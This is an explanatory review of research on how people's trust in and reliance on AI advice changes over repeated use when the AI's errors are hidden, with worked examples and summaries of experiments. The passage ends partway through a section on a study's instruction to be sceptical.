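# How people's trust in AI advice changes over repeated use when its errors are hidden

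## What trust, reliance and hidden errors mean

People who repeatedly take advice from an AI system can learn how far to rely on it, but only if they find out when the advice was wrong, and often they never do. Suppose a person photographs lunch every day and asks an AI how many calories it contains. One answer in three is badly off, but the wrong answers look just like the right ones, and nothing that happens afterwards shows which they were. After a few months, this person will have settled into a habit of copying the AI's figures, ignoring them, or doing a bit of both. Researchers have studied how such habits form, first with autopilots and alarms and more recently with AI. Their terms need care because they distinguish between things that everyday speech treats as the same.

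### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's attitude towards an adviser, and researchers usually measure it by asking. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) measured it by having people rate statements such as "I think I can trust the AI" on a seven-point scale. Reliance is what the person does with the advice, and researchers usually measure it by whether the final decision follows the advice. Someone who calls an AI that estimates calories hopeless but still writes down its figure has low trust and high reliance.

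Later work on AI advice takes this distinction largely from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004). They define trust as the attitude that a person or machine will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Beliefs about the machine shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust therefore "guides, but does not completely determine" reliance. An operator may trust a machine and mean to use it, yet lack the time to switch it on, or find that doing so takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect reliance. A person who is confident in their own portion estimates may ignore an AI they think well of, and a tired person may copy a figure they doubt. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a client who distrusts a bank adviser but follows the advice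 because it still seems the best option available. A rise in trust ratings alone is therefore weak evidence that people have started to follow the advice more.

### How reliance goes wrong

Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Lee and See use the older words misuse and disuse for roughly the same two errors. When an automated navigation system malfunctioned on the cruise ship Royal Majesty, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake by rejecting automated controllers that could have helped them.

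Calibration is the match between how much a person relies on an adviser and how often the adviser is right. Lee and See apply the term to trust, and use "resolution" for how finely a person's trust distinguishes better machines from worse ones. Someone who has about the same trust in a machine that is right 60% of the time as in one that is right 95% of the time has poor resolution, even if that level of trust suits one of the two.

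Good calibration does not guarantee good decisions. Suppose the calorie AI is right on two days in three, the person alone would be right on one day in three, and the person cannot tell the AI's good days from its bad ones. If they follow it on a random two-thirds of days, their reliance matches its accuracy, but they are right on only 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9 of days. Following it every day would make them right on 6/9. Schemmer and colleagues, drawing on earlier work on robots, state the general rule that if nobody can detect the errors, a person should always follow an AI that is more accurate on average than they are, and never follow one that is less accurate. A sensible policy can therefore include some over-reliance. But the rule requires the person to know which of the two is more accurate.

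Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of searching for evidence oneself. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes two kinds of error that result. People make errors of commission when they follow an automated instruction without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. They make errors of omission when they miss a problem because the machine didn't point it out. Skitka designed a simulated flight task that made both possible. Participants knew that their gauges and map were always accurate and that their computer aid was fallible. The aid gave no prompt on six of 100 events, and on another six it gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted.

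The lunch case has no gauge to check the AI against. A person who copies a wrong calorie figure has over-relied on the AI, but they had little other evidence to neglect, so automation bias is at most part of the explanation.

Complacency is checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants. When errors are hidden, a person who does not know the error rate cannot work out how much checking is warranted. A person can be complacent for months without harm if the system happens to be right throughout. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey observed that researchers had typically treated complacency and automation bias as separate problems, and proposed a single attention-based model of both.

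### The judge-adviser experiment

To measure how advice affects a decision, a researcher needs to know what the person would have decided without it. In a judge-adviser experiment, the person (the judge) answers a question, receives advice and then answers again. If the researcher recorded only the final answer, agreement with the AI could mean either that the advice persuaded the person or that the person had already reached the same answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies of reliance on AI, 20 of which used a design of this kind with two or more steps.

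Schemmer and colleagues asked participants to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. For each review, participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's and could then change theirs. The AI was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers chose sixteen reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. Participants learned the right answers for two practice reviews but not for these sixteen.

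The invented figures below apply the same design to nine lunches. A researcher has weighed the ingredients and knows the true calorie count, but the person does not. An estimate counts as right if it is within 50 calories of the true count. The AI is wrong on days 3, 6 and 9.

| Day | True figure | First estimate | AI's advice | Final estimate | Weight of advice | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
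| 1 | 600 | 600 | 600 | 600 | none | both right from the start |
| 2 | 700 | 500 | 700 | 700 | 1 | mistake repaired |
| 3 | 450 | 450 | 750 | 450 | 0 | right answer survives |
| 4 | 800 | 600 | 800 | 700 | 0.5 | mistake remains |
| 5 | 500 | 700 | 500 | 500 | 1 | mistake repaired |
| 6 | 650 | 650 | 450 | 450 | 1 | right answer lost |
| 7 | 550 | 350 | 550 | 350 | 0 | mistake remains |
| 8 | 900 | 600 | 900 | 900 | 1 | mistake repaired |
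| 9 | 600 | 400 | 400 | 400 | none | both wrong from the start |

The weight of advice is the distance the person moved, divided by the distance they would have had to move to adopt the advice in full:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it. On day 4 the weight was 0.5, because the person moved from 600 to 700 when the AI had advised 800. Days 1 and 9 have no weight, because the formula would divide by zero. The average over the other seven days is 4.5/7, or 0.64. This average doesn't measure whether it was wise to move. Days 2 and 6 both have a weight of 1, although the advice corrected a mistake on day 2 and caused one on day 6.

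The switch rate is the share of initial disagreements in which the person dropped their own answer for the AI's. The person and the AI disagreed at first on seven days, and the person switched on four of them (days 2, 5, 6 and 8), so the rate is 4/7, or 57%. Some researchers divide by all nine decisions instead, which gives 4/9, or 44%. Raees and Papangelis describe it one way in their main text and the other way in their appendix, so comparing switch rates across studies requires checking the denominator.

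Schemmer and colleagues devised two further measures that take account of who was right. Relative AI reliance is how often a person who starts out wrong and receives correct advice ends up right. This happened on three of the five days that qualify (2, 4, 5, 7 and 8), which gives 60%. Relative self-reliance is how often a person who starts out right and receives wrong advice keeps the correct answer. The person did so on one of two such days (3 and 6), which gives 50%. The two figures need to be read together, because a person who refused all advice would score 100% for relative self-reliance and zero for relative AI reliance. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, warns against mistaking such blanket refusal for good judgment.

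Day 9 falls outside both measures because the person and the AI made the same mistake, so the advice changed nothing. Schemmer and colleagues leave such cases out of their count of over-reliance. If over-reliance simply means following wrong advice, the person over-relied on two of the three days when the AI was wrong. The narrower definition suits a study of the AI's influence, while the broader one is better for finding out how many AI errors get through to the final decision.

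An employer could calculate the weight of advice and the switch rate from ordinary records of first and final answers. The other two measures require knowing the correct answers, so laboratories can report them but most workplaces cannot. Laboratory studies are also limited. Raees and Papangelis note that most score each decision separately and few follow how reliance develops over time.

### Sensitivity and criterion

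A reviewer may miss an AI's mistakes because they are hard to see or because the reviewer is reluctant to object. Signal detection theory measures these two causes separately. It assumes that every output arouses some suspicion in the reviewer and that wrong outputs arouse more on average, though the levels overlap considerably. For each kind of output, suspicion follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on −d′/2 for right outputs and d′/2 for wrong ones. The distance between the centres, d′, is the reviewer's sensitivity, or how well the reviewer can tell wrong outputs from right ones. The reviewer calls an output wrong when suspicion passes a threshold c, the criterion, so a reviewer with a higher c is more reluctant to object.

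Write Φ(x) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Then

hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)

false alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

The hit rate, or catch rate, is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer calls wrong. The false alarm rate is the share of right outputs that the reviewer calls wrong. A researcher can calculate d′ and c from these two rates. d′ is z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate), where z is the inverse of Φ, and c is minus the average of the two z values.

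Suppose an AI gives 30 wrong answers and 60 right ones about 90 lunches. A reviewer with sensitivity d′ = 2 and criterion c = 0 catches 84% of the wrong answers, about 25, and rejects 16% of the right ones, about 10. With c = 1, the same reviewer objects less often, catching 15 wrong answers and rejecting one or two right ones. Errors are hidden when d′ is zero. With c = 1, the reviewer then catches about 5 wrong answers and rejects about 10 right ones. A warning might lower c to −1. The reviewer would then catch about 25 wrong answers but also reject about 50 of the 60 right ones. Greater suspicion can't help a reviewer with zero sensitivity tell wrong answers from right ones, so a catch rate is hard to interpret without a false alarm rate.

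*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar distinction for decisions made with advice. It defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree (4/7 in the table), and it separates the loss from following the AI too often or too seldom from the loss from following it on the wrong occasions. It compares the person with a rational decision-maker who has the same information. If nothing in that information distinguishes the AI's good answers from its bad ones, even the rational decision-maker can do no better than always side with the person or the AI, whichever is more accurate overall.

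Measuring a catch rate requires outputs that somebody knows are wrong. One way to get them is to place known mistakes, called seeded errors, among real outputs.

### Error rate, recognisability and feedback

Studies of repeated AI advice vary how often the AI errs, whether people can recognise an individual error, and whether they later learn the correct answer. These factors are easy to confuse because they all affect how much people can know about the AI.

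An AI's error rate depends on which questions it is given. The hotel-review AI was wrong on 14% of reviews in general and on 50% of the ones participants saw.

A hidden error is a wrong answer that the person cannot recognise as wrong when deciding whether to use it. Whether an error is hidden depends on both the answer and the reader. Most people would notice that 5,000 calories is wrong for a green salad, but perhaps only a dietitian would notice an estimate of 450 calories for a meal that contains 650.

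Ground-truth feedback means being told the correct answer after the decision by a source other than the adviser, so asking the AI whether it is sure does not count. If the feedback reveals a pattern in the errors, such as underestimating soup, the person can recognise the next error of that kind. Without a pattern, the person can learn only the error rate, and only slowly. Over 30 lunches, an AI that is right two-thirds of the time could easily be right on as few as 15 or as many as 25.

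Without feedback, people can count only the errors they recognise. If they recognise half of the AI's errors, an AI that is wrong a third of the time will seem wrong a sixth of the time. If they recognise none, using the AI 300 times gives them no more direct evidence of its accuracy than using it once, and their reliance can match its accuracy only by luck or through some indirect clue.

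## How far people trust AI advice before they have tested it

People have some expectation of how good an AI's advice will be before they first ask for it. Without feedback, this expectation can last for as long as they use the AI.

Suppose one person expects the calorie AI to be right 90% of the time and another expects 30%, and each holds that belief as firmly as if it rested on ten past lunches. Both then eat 30 lunches and learn the true calorie count after each one. The AI is right about 20 of them. Under the standard Bayesian rule for learning a proportion, the first person now expects the AI to be right (9 + 20)/(10 + 30), or 72.5%, of the time, and the second expects (3 + 20)/(10 + 30), or 57.5%. The gap between them has shrunk from 60 percentage points to 15. If they never learn a true count and cannot recognise an error, their expectations stay at 90% and 30% under this rule, though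 real people's trust may still drift for other reasons.

The expectations people bring to an AI can make their judgments worse when its advice is poor. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), participants read game-show transcripts and judged who was lying, with advice from an AI. When the AI was poor and nobody told them so, they detected fewer truths than they could have alone, partly because their expectations of AI in general led them to rely on it too much. Their performance recovered once they learned how accurate the AI was.

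### Whether people favour algorithms or avoid them

In experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), participants who had not seen an algorithm perform chose its forecast more often than their own or another person's. These participants were in the control groups, as the experiments were about how people choose after they have seen an algorithm make mistakes. Researchers had long assumed that people start out distrusting algorithms, and the paper cited a range of studies in which people preferred forecasts from a human to better ones from an algorithm.

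Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, studied how people treat advice from an algorithm whose record they have not seen. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds, one pound below the true weight. The researchers told some participants that this was the average guess of people in an earlier experiment, and told others that an algorithm had calculated it from such guesses. Both descriptions were true. On average, people moved 45% of the way from their first guess to the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they thought it came from other people. The label made a similar difference when people forecast the rankings of pop songs (37% against 21%) and when they predicted how a stranger would rate a potential date (38% against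 26%). Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the dating result. On average, these researchers expected people to give the algorithm's advice less weight than advice from other people.

Even a weight of 0.45 on the advice was too low. People advised by one randomly chosen person usually do best to average that person's guess with their own, and this advice pooled the guesses of 415 people. Participants favoured the algorithm over other people but still gave their own guesses too much weight. The preference for the algorithm weakened when people had to choose between its estimate and their own. Professionals who regularly made forecasts gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

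Dietvorst and colleagues measured which forecaster people chose and how that choice changed after they saw the algorithm err. Logg and colleagues instead measured how much the same advice influenced people when only its label differed, which is more relevant to trust at first use.

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 participants and found a slight aversion to AI on average, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The aversion varied with the domain and how the AI was labelled, and they argue that it is often a product of how researchers study it. MIT Sloan describes another meta-analysis, of more than 160 studies, in which people preferred AI when they thought it more capable than humans and the task did not call for personalisation, and avoided it when they thought it less capable. If so, a person who believes that computers are good at measuring food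 will trust a calorie AI from the first day, whether or not its estimates are accurate.

In the weight-guessing experiment the advice was nearly perfect, so relying more on the algorithm made people more accurate. In *Trust and reliance on AI*, Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024) examined the harm from following wrong AI advice. They found that merely knowing that advice came from an AI led people to follow it even when it contradicted the available information and their own assessment. This often left them worse off, and it also had undesired effects on third parties.

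Voorter (2026), in *Preferences for ChatGPT vs. Human Advisers*, describes their task as a trust game, in which a person decides whether to risk money on another player's cooperation. Wrong advice to hold back can therefore cost the other player money as well. Voorter ran a simplified version with 71 participants, nearly all aged 18 to 24, who followed advice about equally often whether they thought it came from ChatGPT or from another person. This is only weak evidence against the effect, because Voorter had calculated that the experiment needed at least 104 participants, but it suggests that the AI label may matter less in some settings than in others.

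### Answers in place of "I don't know"

Saying "I don't know" protects people from acting on a guess. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether AI advice makes people less willing to say it. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*. Participants could always decline to answer, and some could also consult an AI.

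The researchers chose details that rarely appear in online text, and a model (Step 3.5 Flash) that almost always got them wrong. Participants in Study 1a queried the model live, while those in later studies saw its prerecorded answers. Participants chose whether to see the AI's answer in every study except Study 4, where it appeared automatically. In the paid conditions, they gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

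| Study | Paid for accuracy | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | no | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | no | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | no | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | no | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | no | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People almost stopped saying "I don't know" when an AI was available. The share of correct answers fell by more than half in the unpaid conditions, so some people must have given up correct answers for the AI's wrong ones. If the AI's answers had only replaced "I don't know" responses, that share would have stayed the same.

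Payment helped somewhat. In Study 3, which reminded people of the stakes before every question, paid participants consulted the AI on 4.5 of the six questions, against 5.3 for unpaid participants, and got more answers right. But they would still have done better without the AI. Participants lost nothing when they declined to answer. Based on the averages in the table, paid participants without AI got 27% of questions right and 32% wrong, losing about half a cent per question, while those with AI got 16% right and 76% wrong, losing about six cents.

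People in Study 2 also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Without AI or payment, their average confidence was 30, close to the 28% of questions they got right. With AI, confidence rose to 76 and accuracy fell to 10%. People rated their confidence even on questions they declined to answer, so part of the rise could reflect fewer declined questions. That part is small, because even if people had given every declined question a confidence rating of zero, the questions they answered without AI would have averaged only about 36.

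### Cognitive surrender

The errors in the film questions were hidden from anyone who didn't remember the film. By contrast, Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used problems that people could in principle check for themselves. They took seven short puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle from the test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat alone would cost $1.10. The ball costs 5 cents.

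In one experiment, 238 people could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o while solving puzzles, and 121 people solved them without AI. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer on some puzzles and a tempting wrong answer on others, each time with a short explanation. People without AI got 46% of the puzzles right. Those with AI got 71% right when the chatbot was set to be correct and 32% when it was set to be wrong.

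Shaw and Nave call this pattern cognitive surrender, meaning that people adopt an AI's answer as their own with little or no scrutiny. People opened the chat on only 53% of the puzzles where the chatbot would have been wrong, but when they did, they followed its wrong answer 80% of the time. They therefore followed wrong advice on about 42% of those puzzles.

The experiment recorded people's answers but not their reasoning, so someone who read the explanation carefully and found it convincing would look the same as someone who copied the answer without reading it. Shaw and Nave also accept that deferring to a better-informed system can be sensible. Their third experiment suggests that people had been neglecting checks they could have made. When the researchers paid for correct answers and told participants immediately whether each answer was right, people rejected 42% of the wrong advice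 they saw, compared with 20% in the control group. They also accepted slightly more of the correct advice, so they were better at telling correct advice from wrong advice, not just more suspicious. Because payment and feedback came together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

Participants who trusted AI more also followed wrong advice more often. They filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so their initial trust may have led them to follow the chatbot, or following it may have raised their trust.

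### How advice removes the doubt that would prompt a check

Checking takes effort, so people tend to do it when they are in doubt. Suppose that a person believes an answer is right with probability p, that acting on a wrong answer costs L, and that a check costs k and always reveals the truth. As far as the person can tell, checking is worthwhile when

(1 − p) × L > k

Advice that raises a person's confidence without raising their accuracy makes them stop checking when a check would be most useful. Suppose they lose 10 points for a wrong answer and 4 points for checking. If they are 30% confident in the answer, they expect to lose 7 points by not checking, so they check. If advice raises their confidence to 76%, they expect to lose only 2.4 points, so they don't check. If the answer has only a 10% chance of being right, their expected loss from not checking is actually 9 points.

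Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent AI answer lowers the threshold at which people feel they know enough to respond, even when it conflicts with their own hunch. Conflicting advice would normally make people less sure. The researchers could not distinguish this explanation from two others, that people trusted the AI or that having a ready-made answer made it feel easier to commit to one. They also did not record whether anyone looked up the answer elsewhere, so they did not test whether having less doubt led people to check less, though this is plausible.

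Doubt is most useful if it is greater when the AI is wrong. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, average confidence was 82 on the puzzles where people could consult the chatbot and 78 on a puzzle where they could not. Confidence did not differ reliably between puzzles where the chatbot was set to be right and those where it was set to be wrong. People were still more likely to be right on the puzzles where they felt surer.

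Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, came closer to measuring whether people check AI advice. They asked people to plan events such as a camping trip and a dinner party, and offered them a plan written by GPT-4 from which the researchers had secretly removed an important step. In the first study, 200 people could choose whether to see the AI's plan, and they asked for it 81% of the time. Of the plans people wrote after seeing it, 15% included the missing step, compared with 30% of the plans people wrote without it. These are errors of omission in Skitka's sense. People who asked for help may have been worse planners, so in a second study the researchers assigned 300 people at random to receive AI plans or not. This time they removed three steps. People who saw the AI's plans included 18% of the missing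 steps, and the others included 25%. People who saw the AI's plans still wrote more complete plans overall.

People who received the AI's plans in the second study also became more confident in the AI, although nobody told them whether the plans were good. Trust can therefore rise through use alone, at least briefly. The researchers found no reliable difference in confidence when participants went on to another event without AI.

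The evidence that advice also raised people's confidence in themselves is weaker. Colombatto and colleagues conclude that it did, based on a barely significant difference in how closely people's confidence after the task followed their confidence before it. But average self-confidence was no higher in the group that received advice. Marcoccia and colleagues found a much larger rise, but it was in people's confidence in a particular answer, which can increase without people thinking any better of their own abilities.

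### What a single session with a weak AI cannot show

Researchers make an AI err often to observe enough mistakes in a short experiment. Students in *Think Before You Accept* (2026) saw eight AI writing suggestions, four of which had deliberate flaws. The paper warns that current models make such mistakes much less often, and that its acceptance rates do not estimate acceptance in ordinary use. The same caution applies to the 80% in Shaw and Nave's experiment and the 3% in Study 1b of Marcoccia and colleagues.

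Participants also bring expectations from using better systems. In July 2026 Marcoccia and colleagues asked three stronger models, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, their film questions. All three failed the hardest question but often got the others right. Someone used to such models might reasonably trust an unnamed chatbot in an experiment, and a confidence of 76 would be about right for an AI that is correct three times in four. No one has tested whether people would give up saying "I don't know" to the same extent with a mostly accurate AI.

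Some of the over-reliance on AI seen in laboratory studies may come from how the studies are designed. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023) suspected that long series of similar tasks make participants complacent. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, they compared several study designs and found indications that the common ones encourage over-reliance.

The experiments were also short. Participants answered six questions in Marcoccia and colleagues' study, solved seven puzzles in Shaw and Nave's, and planned four events in Colombatto and colleagues'. This is enough to observe people's initial trust and its immediate effects, but too little to tell whether they would still trust the AI after hundreds of uses.

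## How trust changes when people can see the errors

When people can see at least some of an AI's errors, they have evidence to learn from. Experiments on this easier case show how well people use that evidence.

### Counting right and wrong answers

The simplest way to learn how accurate an AI is would be to keep count. Bayesian statistics does this with the Beta distribution, which describes a belief about an unknown proportion by two numbers, a and b. They work like a tally of right and wrong answers. The person's estimate of the AI's accuracy is a/(a + b), and a larger total means a firmer belief. Each right answer adds 1 to a, and each wrong answer adds 1 to b. After s right answers and f wrong ones,

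estimated accuracy = (a + s) / (a + b + s + f)

The optimist in the earlier lunch example, who expected the calorie AI to be right 90% of the time, starts with a = 9 and b = 1. The sceptic, who expected 30%, starts with a = 3 and b = 7. Suppose both learn the true calorie count for ten lunches, and the AI is wrong on three of them.

| Day | AI's answer | Optimist's estimate | Sceptic's estimate |
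|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 90.0% | 30.0% |
| 1 | right | 90.9% | 36.4% |
| 2 | right | 91.7% | 41.7% |
| 3 | wrong | 84.6% | 38.5% |
| 4 | right | 85.7% | 42.9% |
| 5 | right | 86.7% | 46.7% |
| 6 | wrong | 81.3% | 43.8% |
| 7 | right | 82.4% | 47.1% |
| 8 | right | 83.3% | 50.0% |
| 9 | wrong | 78.9% | 47.4% |
| 10 | right | 80.0% | 50.0% |

The error on day 3 lowers the optimist's estimate by seven points, while the right answer on day 2 raises it by less than one. Trust can therefore fall quickly and recover slowly without being irrational, because someone who already expects right answers learns little from another one. The sceptic's estimate moves more after a right answer than after a wrong one.

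Ten answers also leave a lot of uncertainty. Someone who started with no opinion (a = b = 1) would now estimate the AI's accuracy at 8/12, or 67%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 89%.

The rule works only if the AI is equally likely to err on every question, its accuracy stays the same, and the person learns every outcome.

### Ratings that do not move

In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) compared people's beliefs about an AI with this rule. They reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people each completed 30 tasks with AI help, ten each on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each task, participants learned whether the AI had been right, then rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right in future.

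On average, ratings moved in the right direction but only about half as far as the rule implied (a slope of 0.49). However, 67% of the time the rating did not change at all, and when it did, it moved about as far as the rule implied (a slope of 0.95). The overall average can make people appear to learn slowly, because if one person lowers their rating by ten points after an error and another doesn't change theirs, the average is the same as if both had lowered it by five.

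Leaving out the unchanged ratings tends to raise the slope, so Biswas and colleagues do not conclude that people who changed their ratings were near-perfect learners. An unchanged rating also doesn't prove the person's belief stayed the same. For example, the optimist's estimate rises by only one point on day 5, and few people would move a slider for that.

Rounding is unlikely to fully explain the unchanged ratings, because small changes in belief should add up to a visible change in the rating. Some people never changed their rating within any task. Their ratings started about 30 points away from the AI's actual accuracy and ended just as far away, while everyone else's went from about 31 points away to 21. The feedback was equally surprising for both groups. Many people whose ratings stayed flat in one task changed them in another, so failing to update was not simply a fixed trait.

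### Algorithm aversion

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found in *Algorithm Aversion* that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. Participants chose whether to tie their pay to the algorithm's forecasts or to a human's. Those who had watched the algorithm perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the human.

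People could lose confidence in the algorithm faster and still be following the counting rule. Participants who had not seen the algorithm perform tended to prefer it, and an error reduces trust more when expectations are higher. But counting would not lead people to prefer the forecaster with the worse record unless they had started out much surer that the human was good than that the algorithm was.

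Later evidence is mixed. Reviewing earlier work in *Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues (2024) note that few experiments have repeated this test of how trust changes with experience. Prahl and Van Swol (2017) found that people gave an algorithm's advice much less weight after one bad round, and that the drop was smaller for human advice. In several other experiments, people relied more on algorithms as they saw them make accurate predictions.

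In *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* (2021), Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues asked 1,511 people to predict whether couples who had met through speed dating would want a second date. Participants who learned the outcome after each prediction gave the AI's advice more weight overall than those who never did, but they gave it less weight just after following it had made them less accurate. Participants who never learned the outcomes showed no such drop, since they couldn't tell which advice had made them less accurate.

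### When rejecting advice leads to more rejection

Gill and colleagues studied how each experience with an algorithm affected a person's next decision. They had 88 people play 50 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against another person, with advice from an algorithm that looked for patterns in the opponent's moves. Each player chose a move, saw the algorithm's recommendation and could then switch. After each round, players could work out how their first choice and the advice would each have done.

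Players responded to what they had chosen and how it had turned out. If they had been counting the algorithm's errors, they would have judged it by how its advice would have done, whether or not they had followed it. The table shows how often players rejected the next round's advice when it contradicted their first choice.

| Result of the round | After following advice | After rejecting advice |
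|---|---|---|
| Win | 16% | 79% |
| Draw | 28% | 79% |
| Loss | 37% | 58% |

The worse players did after following advice, the more likely they were to reject it next time. After rejecting advice, they were as likely to reject it again if they drew as if they won. Some of the gap between the columns exists because some people reject advice more often in general, but a gap remained when the researchers compared rounds played by the same person. After a draw, the odds of rejecting advice were about 2.6 times as high if the player had rejected the previous advice as if they had followed it. The odds were also higher after rejecting advice and losing than after following it and drawing, unless the player could see that the advice would have won.

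In this game, players who often rejected advice and those who rarely did moved further apart, whereas under the counting rule the optimist and the sceptic end up closer together. Still, the more winning advice players received in the first five rounds, the less they rejected later.

The algorithm's advantage was hard to notice because always following its advice would have raised a player's chance of winning a round from 31% to only 35%, or about two extra wins in 50 rounds. When the opponent was a copy of the algorithm, people rejected advice more often overall (44% of the time, compared with 35%), and losing after following advice no longer made them more likely to reject it next time.

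### Stated and observed accuracy

People often hear a figure for an AI's accuracy before they see how it performs. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) tested how much that figure matters once people have some experience with the model. In their first experiment, 1,994 people predicted whether speed daters would want to see their date again, then saw a model's prediction and could revise their own. Everyone saw the same predictions, but the researchers told some participants that the model had been 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate on earlier data and gave others no figure.

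After 20 predictions, participants saw a single screen showing their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was always 80%. They never learned which predictions had been wrong. Before this screen, people switched to the model's answer more often when they had been told the model was highly accurate. The stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in switch rates before the screen and 1.4% afterwards. Bonuses for correct answers made no detectable difference.

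After the screen, people in every group agreed with the model more often, including those who had expected 95% accuracy and saw 80%. Counting the model's errors would have lowered that group's estimate of it. Agreement probably rose because the screen also showed people their own accuracy, and only 3.4% of participants had matched or beaten the model. Whether to follow an AI depends on whether it is more accurate than the person, so someone can think less of an AI than before and still have better reason to follow it.

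This effect had a limit. In a second experiment, researchers told some people that the model was 90% accurate, then showed them that it had been right only 55% of the time. These people did not reliably follow it more afterwards, even if they had done worse than 55% themselves. A third experiment, with 1,042 people, showed participants a model that got 55%, 80% or 100% of its first 20 predictions right, then gave everyone the same second set. People followed the model more on the second set if it had done better on the first, whether the researchers had described it as 50% or 90% accurate.

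It's not obvious that 20 predictions should count for so much. The accuracy figures in the first experiment came from tests on 500 speed daters, although participants heard only that the data set was large. If the new cases resembled those in the test, 16 right answers out of 20 should hardly have changed a belief in 95% accuracy:

(475 + 16) / (500 + 20) = 94%

Yin and colleagues point out that relying on one's own experience is sensible when the cases an AI handles in use differ from those it was tested on. It can also lead people to distrust a good model that happens to make errors early on.

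### An adviser that gets worse and then recovers

In Peters and Scharlau (2025), *Interacting with fallible AI*, the advice got worse partway through. The 131 participants sorted 216 images into two categories, first alone and then, in a later session, with advice they believed came from an AI. Some sorted abstract shapes, and others judged whether pictures were real photographs or AI-generated. The researchers had made up the advice, which had a 90% chance of being right for the first 72 images, then 75%, 60% and 45% for the next three sets of 24, and 90% again for the last 72.

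Peters and Scharlau do not describe any feedback on individual answers in the main task. Participants could therefore notice an error only by judging for themselves that the advice was wrong, so errors were only partly visible.

The researchers measured performance with d′, which here measures how well people told the two kinds of image apart, not how well they told wrong advice from right. It averaged 0.95 when people worked alone. With advice, it was about 2.0 for the first 72 images, 1.3 to 1.4 while the advice was poor, and 2.0 again at the end. The researchers had expected the poor advice to teach people to reject errors, so that they would do better after it than before, but people did not do better.

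It would be easy to assume that people lost faith in the AI and then regained it. But performance would have fallen and recovered in much the same way if nobody had changed their behaviour at all. Over the whole session, people accepted 85.5% of right advice and 45.2% of wrong advice, which means that they rejected 54.8% of the wrong advice. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, those rates produce

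0.9 × 0.855 + 0.1 × 0.548 = 82% correct answers

With the 60% average accuracy of the three poor sets, they produce 73%. The measured values of d′ correspond to about 84% and 75%.

When the AI was wrong, people accepted its advice 45% of the time (2,595 cases), but this overstates how often it misled them, because in 1,270 of those cases they had already given the same wrong answer in the first session. People switched to the AI's answer 35% of the time when they had been right alone and the AI was wrong, and 74% of the time when they had been wrong alone and the AI was right.

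One table in the paper swaps these switching figures, as if people had switched to wrong advice 65% of the time and to right advice only 26%. This is impossible because people would then have refused right advice at least 5,627 times, but the same table counts only 3,266 refusals. A separate breakdown by experimental group has the figures in the correct order, as does the text.

The counts imply that people were right about 66% of the time alone and 79% with advice. Always copying the advice would have made them right 80% of the time. Nobody repeated the task without advice, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the images a second time.

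#### The instruction to be sceptical

The researchers told all participants that the AI was very good at the task but could make errors. They also told about half of them that its errors could be obvious to humans, that human intuition was a useful guide to the less obvious ones, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

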